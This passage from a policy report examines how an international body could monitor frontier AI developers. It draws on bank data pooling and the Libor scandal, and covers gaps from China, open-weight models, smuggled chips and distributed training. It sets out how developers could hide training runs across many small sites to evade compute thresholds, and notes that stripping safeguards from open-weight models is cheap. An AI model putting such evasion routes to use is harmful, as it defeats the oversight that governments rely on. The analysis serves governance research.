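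Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI has 1.74 million H100-equivalents, for example, builds on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed the electrical power of its computing over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An authority that used Epoch AI's estimate to check a declaration from OpenAI would largely be comparing one of the company's statements with another.

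Secrecy at one company can also make estimates for others worse. The curves that relate test scores to compute are based on models from developers that publish their model sizes and data. If Meta and Alibaba stopped publishing these, Epoch AI would have fewer recent models with which to calibrate its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Company statements still have some value as a cross-check when the company made them for another purpose. A developer may want a regulator to think it has trained only modest models, while telling investors it has enormous computing power. It would struggle to understate both without hurting its share price or misleading its shareholders. Permit applications are useful for a similar reason. A company has to apply for its generators while it is planning the building, often before it has decided which model to train there, and the application has to cover every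 generator it intends to install.

Companies still choose much of what they tell investors. Morningstar reports that an early draft of SpaceX's share prospectus put the cost of building two groups of AI computers at $2.7 million per megawatt, and that the company deleted the figure from a later version. Outsiders know about it only because the research firm PitchBook had seen the draft. A developer that knew officials were using its public statements to estimate its training compute would have another reason to leave information out.

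A national authority could replace some of these statements with better data by requiring chip makers to report deliveries, electricity companies to report each data centre's power use, and cloud providers to hand over billing records. The authority would then know how many chips there were and when they were busy, and the main uncertainties would be utilisation and the purpose of the work. In the earlier example, knowing the exact number of chips and days would narrow the range from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.7, or about 4.7 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The authority could then be fairly confident that this developer had stayed below 10^26 FLOP, if the chips used 16-bit numbers.

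A government could not compel AI companies in a rival country to report. It could buy satellite images of their data centres and estimate chip sales from public accounts, but these would mainly indicate computing capacity. To learn the size of a particular training run, it would still need the developer's own figures, a leak or an inspector in the building.

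## Pooled supervisory data on multinational banks

Bank supervisors also need information about companies they cannot compel to report. An American supervisor can demand figures from an American bank but not from a French one, although the failure of either could bring down the other. Since 2013, supervisors of the world's largest banks have sent data they collect at home to a shared database, the International Data Hub. The Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel owned by central banks, runs the hub. It is the closest existing model for an international body that would pool AI companies' declarations, because the banks supply the data themselves.

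### Why supervisors began to share

*Remarks at the BIS International Data Hub 10th Anniversary Conference* (Hsu, 2023) traces the hub to the 2008 financial crisis, when supervisors were scrambling to learn how much banks stood to lose through firms such as Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. Each supervisor knew its own banks' exposures, but nobody knew the total.

Hsu gave the speech as acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. He had seen an earlier version of the problem as an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the mid-2000s, large banks were buying top-rated securities that yielded, say, 0.25 percent and insuring them against default for 0.15 percent. The remaining 0.10 percent looked like a riskless profit, so most reports to senior managers left the trade out. Officials at the commission and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared their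 information and made a table with a row for each bank and a column for each insurer. The totals showed how heavily the banks relied on a few insurers, some of which later went bankrupt.

Suppose one insurer owes $3 billion to each of ten banks in ten countries. Each supervisor sees a potential loss that its own bank could survive, but the insurer may be unable to pay the full $30 billion, even though every bank has reported accurately. Supervisors built the hub mainly to find such dangers by adding up figures they already believed, whereas an AI monitoring system would also have to check whether the figures were true.

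From late 2008, supervisors exchanged lists of each bank's twenty largest exposures to other banks, to non-bank financial firms and to ordinary companies, according to Tissot and Bese Goksu's *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*. The hub took over this work in March 2013. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, described the new database as a response to gaps in information before the crisis (FSB, 2013).

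### From the bank to the hub

In October 2023, Hsu counted 30 participating banks from 11 jurisdictions. Regulators judged 25 of them to be banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and the other five mattered mainly to their own countries.

The supervisors introduced common templates in three phases. Banks first reported how much their largest counterparties (the other parties to their deals) owed them. They then reported their largest sources of funding, an area that FSB (2014) called a substantial gap in the data. The third template covers a bank's whole balance sheet, broken down by country, sector, type of instrument, currency and maturity.

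The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Report of Institution-to-Aggregate Granular Data* explains how the third template works in the United States. Eight banks must file it every quarter, within 50 days of the quarter's end, or 65 days for the quarter that ends the year. The Federal Reserve can require reports under oath. It sends the data to the hub, which combines them with data from other countries and produces reports for the supervisors. Each filing takes a bank an estimated 579 hours, and filing costs the eight banks about $1.3 million a year in total.

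Only designated staff at the banks' home supervisors receive the hub's confidential reports, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Selected international institutions sometimes receive aggregated versions, if all the supervisors agree. The participating authorities examined one another's confidentiality rules before joining.

Supervisors use the reports to see where many banks depend on the same borrower, lender or market. Hsu recalls that when investors began to fear a Greek default in 2011, the hub's predecessor was the only source that showed authorities the whole system's exposure to the troubled governments and banks. German authorities use data on the largest banks, along with other statistics, to estimate how problems at one institution could spread to others, according to the IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022).

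### Why the supervisors can use banks' own figures

Supervisors can send examiners into a bank to look at the loan files behind a figure, and outside auditors check its annual accounts. The Federal Reserve has also aligned the template's definitions with those in its other reports where it could, so a bank that falsified one return would have to make matching changes in several others.

A loan between two banks allows a further check:

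Bank A's reported claim on Bank B ≈ Bank B's reported funding from Bank A

If Bank A reports that it has lent Bank B $6 billion and Bank B reports receiving $4 billion, at least one figure is wrong or the banks are counting differently. Bank A could not hide the loan without help from Bank B, which may answer to another government. The hub's templates make such comparisons possible, although its published description presents it as a tool for analysing links between banks rather than for catching false returns.

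Counterparty matching has gaps. Banks list only their largest counterparties, so a loan may appear on the lender's list but be too small for the borrower's. A bank that issues bonds often does not know who holds them. Accounting rules for derivatives also differ between countries. If two banks owe each other $50 billion and $48 billion, one country's rules may let them report only the $2 billion difference, while another's may require both full amounts. On the American form, banks report the full amounts so that supervisors can compare banks under different rules.

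Counterparties also do not confirm that a bank has described a deal fairly. The examiner in Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy found that in 2008 the bank temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet at the end of a quarter by recording short-term borrowing as sales. The firms on the other side could have confirmed every exchange of cash and securities, even though Lehman had misled investors about what the exchanges meant.

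### Libor, a figure without a counterparty

Several of the banks that now report to the hub for years manipulated Libor, the London interbank offered rate. Libor was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and lenders used it to set interest on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars.

Every working day, each bank on the Libor panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow if it asked for offers just before 11 a.m. For much of this period, 16 banks submitted estimates for the dollar rate, and dollar Libor was the average of the middle eight. A bank could submit an estimate without having borrowed anything, so there might be no transaction to check it against.

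Britain's Financial Services Authority found that traders at Barclays had asked more than 250 times between 2005 and 2009 for submissions to Libor, or to a similar euro rate, that would benefit their positions. A trader with $100 billion of three-month contracts would gain $2.5 million from a favourable move of 0.01 percentage points. During the financial crisis, Barclays also submitted low rates so that it would not appear short of money. In June 2012 it agreed to pay about $450 million to British and American authorities. UBS and Deutsche Bank later paid larger penalties.

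Dropping the extreme answers limited the damage one dishonest bank could do, but it helped little in 2008, when every bank on the panel wanted to look healthy. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the contributors have a reason to make in the same direction. An international body would have the same problem if it combined incident reports from ten AI developers that all preferred to understate their incidents.

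In spring 2008 the Wall Street Journal compared banks' Libor submissions with the cost of insuring against each bank's default, and several submissions looked too low. But the measures differed enough that banks could dispute the comparison. The strongest evidence came from traders' messages, which the banks had kept and investigators could demand. Even with such messages, prosecutors could struggle to prove a submission false. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because the government had failed to prove that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

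Libor differed from the hub in other ways besides lacking a counterparty. British regulators did not directly regulate Libor submissions until 2013, and a tiny change in the rate could earn a trader a large profit. It is less clear who would profit from a false return to the hub. The hub's data are also secret, so outsiders cannot judge their accuracy. Even before 2013, the Libor banks had supervisors and auditors, but they failed for years to stop the manipulation. Inspection is much more effective when inspectors can compare the reported figure with a transaction. Dollar Libor ended in 2023, and its main replacement is calculated from actual overnight loans.

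### Which AI figures have a counterparty

| Information | Who else may have a record | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought | The manufacturer or reseller | Where the chips are now |
| Chip-hours rented | The cloud provider | What the customer used them for |
| Incident that reached another company | The victim, if it noticed | Whose agent was responsible, and why it acted |
| Purpose of a run on the developer's own chips | Usually nobody | Whether it trained a new model or was an experiment |
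| Incident confined to a laboratory's computers | Usually nobody | Whether it happened at all |

Chip purchases and cloud rentals resemble loans between banks, and a hub could add them up across borders. Suppose cloud providers in three countries each rent 3 million chip-hours to the same developer. At 40 percent utilisation on chips capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, each country's authority sees about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of computing, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The three records add up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. As with the insurers in Hsu's table, every provider could report truthfully without any authority knowing the total.

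The hub would need to know which companies belonged to the same group. The Federal Reserve's *Instructions for Preparation of the Institution-to-Aggregate Data on Assets and Liabilities* require a bank to file for its whole consolidated group. But GFMA, a trade association for financial firms, warned that some figures might have to remain on a best-efforts basis, because banks cannot compel affiliates outside the group accounts to supply them. An AI developer might have the same problem if it owned 40 percent of the venture that runs its data centre. The reporting rules would have to cover chips that a developer can use as well as chips it owns.

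A developer's decision that an incident is too minor to report is more like a Libor submission. The company estimates how much harm the incident might have caused, it has a stake in the answer, and an outsider would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

Governments could adopt part of the Libor remedy by asking AI developers for recorded events instead of judgements. A developer would report how many times its monitors blocked an agent, or how often an agent reached an outside address without permission. The developer would still take these counts from its own logs, so they would miss anything the logs did not record. But an investigator with access to the logs could prove a count false, which is much harder to do with an opinion about severity.

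### Where AI differs from banking

Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that bank regulation after 2008 is a better model for AI than civil aviation, the more usual comparison. Governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger everyone and left most other banking rules to each country. Stauffacher would similarly apply binding international rules only to models that both are trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. The comparison is persuasive on whom to cover, since frontier developers are as few as the largest banks, but less helpful on how to get reliable data from developers.

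The hub receives its data from agencies that had supervised banks for decades before it existed. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and no American agency has a general right to inspect frontier developers. A similar hub for AI that opened today would have to accept many figures that no official had checked.

Bank supervisors needed years to agree on common templates, even though they started with accounts that companies had long been required to keep. The G20 governments called for better data in 2009, the first template came into use in 2013, and American banks' data from the third template reached the hub in early 2020. AI developers do not yet have a common way of counting training compute, though chip-hours would be easier to standardise.

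The hub's greatest weakness as a model is that China, home to the world's four largest banks by assets, had not joined it by the end of 2021, according to the IMF and FSB's 2022 report. The two bodies had also reported China's absence in 2019. China does contribute to banking statistics that combine all the banks in a country, so it might agree to share a national total for AI chips before sharing data on individual developers. However, other governments could not match a national total with any particular sale or rental.

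The hub is still useful without China because American, European and Japanese supervisors want to know about one another's banks. An AI hub with the same members would omit Chinese developers, which the American government most wants to know about, and China would learn nothing from it about American developers.

Bank supervisors also have a common interest in preventing the next crisis, but a government might gain from hiding a national AI developer's training run. A hub that received its data through that government could not easily detect this. A counterparty's records would help only if the counterparty was abroad. Manufacturers in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, so their records could help check how many chips American companies had received. Huawei relies largely on manufacturers in China, so the same check would not work for its chips.

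Governments that already trust one another could start with much less data than the hub now collects. In *Data sharing*, Tissot (2017) calls sharing a "trust-building exercise" and advises central banks to accept second-best solutions at first. The hub's planners intended to widen access gradually, from home supervisors to central banks and then, for aggregated data, to international institutions (Rahmouni-Rousseau 2014, *Potential use of G-SIB I-I and I-A data for policy*). For AI, the equivalent of the supervisors' first lists would be a list of each cloud provider's twenty largest AI customers and the chip-hours they rented.

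## Developers that no national reporting duty reaches

Even a government that shares everything it receives can pass on only what developers have to declare. A developer may owe no declaration because its country has no reporting law, because it falls below the law's limits, or because it works on a military project that the law exempts. The monitoring system may also miss a developer that reports to a government that doesn't share the reports, builds on someone else's open-weight model, or hides its work.

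### No law, too small or exempt

According to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute that Epoch AI has estimated for frontier models. Developers elsewhere leave a comparatively small gap in reporting, but some train large models. In November 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi released six open-weight models called K2-Horizon. Abu Dhabi is outside the European, American and Chinese jurisdictions that require reports.

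The university nevertheless published more than any of those laws demands. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the size of each model and the number of tokens it was trained on, and the release includes training logs, data and 380 checkpoints, most of them copies of the models saved during training. The largest model uses 23.6 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens, which implies around 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider with enough chips could start from one checkpoint, repeat a stretch of the training and check whether the result matched the next checkpoint. That would be a stronger check than any legal declaration now allows, but the university could stop publishing with its next model.

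Compute thresholds can leave out developers close to the frontier. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said the model was "3 to 6 months behind" the best, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. The larger version uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* puts its training data at 33 trillion tokens. From these two figures, the usual formula estimates training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the EU's threshold and about a tenth of California's. Later stages of training would add to the total and could push it over the EU's threshold, but the amount they add can't be calculated from these figures.

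Revenue limits create another gap. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a model above California's compute threshold without having to send summaries of its internal risks to the state, because its revenue would be below the $500 million limit.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) says that the government, banks and armed forces in China can run open-weight models offline and fine-tune them on classified data. A military that adapts a good commercial model this way needs little training compute, so a compute threshold would probably miss its work even if the law had no military exemption.

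### What Chinese developers publish and what Beijing receives

China's leading developers publish little about compute. DeepSeek's V4 documentation (2026) gives the number of parameters and describes the training data in general terms, but it omits training compute, chips and training time. When Wan and colleagues scored companies on transparency in 2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not disclose their training compute, and neither did the largest American developers. The average score across all companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

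Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), revealed more because they wanted to raise money. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents gave investors figures for spending on research and development compute, which Chinese law does not require developers to declare. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* combined these figures with what the companies had published about their models to estimate how much of the spending went on final training runs.

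Even less information is public about incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists legal duties to report to Chinese authorities for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but no public incident reports. It also lists none from xAI in the United States or Mistral in France. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full safety framework, but Z.ai has said a little more about its procedures. In a survey answer reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025), it described a named incident commander and a protocol for contacting government agencies within 24 hours.

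Beijing receives information that foreign governments do not. Companies must submit filings and cybersecurity reports under Chinese law, and must also tell the authorities when they find illegal AI-generated content or users misusing their services. These reports contain little about loss of control over a model. Beijing also has test results from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In July 2025 the institute published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the institute anonymised most of the results it reported, so a foreign authority could not tell which company to ask about a dangerous result.

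Chinese officials may soon learn more about the country's most advanced AI models, while outsiders learn less. Cheung and Wang describe growing support for "tiered governance", in which developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. It is not yet law, but the Commerce Ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. At those meetings, officials also raised the idea of making leaks of AI technology a national security offence. Such a law could deter Chinese engineers from telling an international body about an undeclared training run.

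### Open-weight models in other people's hands

Chinese open-weight models are popular abroad. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for American developers, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. For the year to February 2026, daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives 41 and 36.5 percent. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a single download might serve a million customers or never be used.

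Usage data support the same conclusion. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the share of requests going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), which cites that figure, also counts more than 200,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Most OpenRouter customers want to choose among models, so they may not be typical.

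Sales figures would be even less informative. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Qwen models to help with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, though neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything.

Someone who modifies one of these models may owe no report. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that changes another developer's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Cursor, an American coding start-up, used a Chinese model called Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Whether the European rule would cover Composer 2 depends on how much training Cursor added.

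A small modification can still be dangerous. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model made by Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of compute. The committees also describe attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately, DeepSeek would have no logs of the attacks. Only the banks could then have reported them, and they might not have known which model was involved.

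### Smuggled chips and scattered training

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 finding that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. At about $41,000 for an H100 chip and its share of a server, that sum would buy about 73,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days at 40 percent utilisation. Smugglers presumably charge more, and many buyers probably shared the chips, so the figures do not show that anyone used them to train a large hidden model. But an authority relying on manufacturers' delivery records would have looked for the chips in the wrong country.

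A developer might also spread its chips over many small sites. With newer algorithms, each site can train a model separately for a while and then exchange a compressed update with the others over an ordinary internet connection. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate what a developer could achieve this way.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and tests a treaty proposed by colleagues there. It would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and require the registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The imaginary developer keeps every site below that limit while inspectors search for it with satellite images, power data and internet records. It has up to two years to train its model, a limit that comes from a formula:

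longest sensible training run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

If progress is fast, a developer that starts later with better technology will overtake one that began a long training run earlier, which limits how long a run is worth continuing. At today's growth rates, that limit is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates two years by assuming that a treaty has slowed progress sharply, but finds that even a six-month run would be enough to pass the relevant thresholds.

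| Target | Sites | Cost of hardware | Compute needed for an equally good model in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as used for Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

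Rahman concludes that scattered training could defeat every existing or proposed compute threshold. The last column makes this less alarming for today's laws. A developer that spent $3.8 billion on 4,706 sites would get a model no better than one trained in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far enough below California's threshold that the developer could train it openly with no duty to the state. The $31 million run would be a similarly pointless way to avoid the EU's threshold. Rahman thinks the last column is somewhat too harsh because it penalises small models trained on a lot of data, which developers like because they are cheap to run. Even so, scattered training is a much greater threat to a treaty with a low limit, which a developer could evade with two sites and $1.6 million.

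The largest estimates are the least certain. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training at once, then extended the results to up to 250 times as many. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś and colleagues (2025) also consider it unclear how far such methods can keep up with training in large data centres.

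Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends the first four.

| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other non-state groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering groups of chips by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
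| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

A registry works well because training scattered across sites wastes computing power and therefore takes more chips, although the location of many existing chips cannot be verified. Counting memory would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about half and force the developer to use more sites and more staff, any of whom might disclose the training. The US Senate has passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training. If a company spent $441 million on chips, its purchases would also be easy to notice. None of these measures would reliably expose a state that could buy the chips itself and threaten the staff.

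### Extending the reach of reporting duties

Governments could make reporting a condition of selling in their markets, as the EU already does. The Hong Kong listings suggest that companies will disclose a good deal to raise money. But such a condition gives a government little leverage over a developer that gives its model away, and none over a military laboratory. For open-weight models, putting the duty on the businesses that use them would be more practical. A government could require its suppliers to name the model behind each product and report incidents involving it. Airbnb and DoorDash could name the models they use even though they have never signed a contract with the developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

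Reporting duties on chip makers would cover more developers, including those that sell nothing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so reports from a handful of manufacturers outside China would cover most new chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this concentration may not last, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The paper also cites an estimate that chips able to measure their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Delivery reports need no new technology and could start much sooner, but they show only who received the chips, not what the chips were used to train.

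A company might move its chips to a subsidiary abroad. American export officials have tried to stop Chinese buyers from doing this. Since 31 May 2026, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a licence wherever it is based, according to Wing VC's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. A reporting law could likewise make a parent company declare training by its whole group. An American law of this kind would cover an American developer's data centre in the Gulf, but not a Gulf developer with no American parent.

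States without reporting laws could promise in a treaty to pass them. A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It would oblige each member to create or empower a national agency and to amend its laws so that the agency could impose penalties. The treaty article with this duty concerns banned research, but the same wording could be used to require declarations of compute and incidents. A treaty could also set a lower compute threshold than national laws do. The thresholds in the proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. To cover military projects, a treaty would have to bind governments as well as companies, as the test-ban treaty does.

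A treaty binds only the states that join it, and China is building its own institution. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang see access to Chinese models as the organization's main attraction. A country that relies on those models may be reluctant to join a system that Beijing opposes.

Other governments would have to rely mainly on their intelligence agencies for information about a hidden state project, and a rival cannot easily check those agencies' findings. Epoch AI's work on smuggling used trade data, which other researchers can examine. Such evidence would carry more weight in an international body, even if it were less precise.

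### What partial coverage is worth

Critics could argue that a few missing developers would make the system worthless, because no state would want to keep to an agreed limit on training while a rival's laboratory went unmonitored. Even a system that covered 95 percent of the roughly 17.1 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would miss 855,000, which could together perform 10^26 FLOP in less than four days. In practice those chips would have many owners, but other states could not be sure of that. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power, but even that share could support many training runs above the legal thresholds.

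The argument is much weaker for incidents. Governments want to know what the most capable models do when they go wrong, and the largest developers usually find out first. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. The House committees think the gap is now shorter. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. On either estimate, a prompt report from a leading developer would give other countries several months to prepare before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

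That benefit depends on how quickly the covered companies notice their own incidents. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August. By then a comparable open-weight model might already have been available, and a warning to other governments would have come too late to be much use.

A limit on training is a harder case because it needs both the United States and China. If both took part, the developers still outside would have a small share of the world's chips, and inspectors could concentrate on finding them. If either stayed out, governments could still learn about dangerous behaviour from the other country's company reports, but could not use those reports to confirm that everyone was keeping to the limit.
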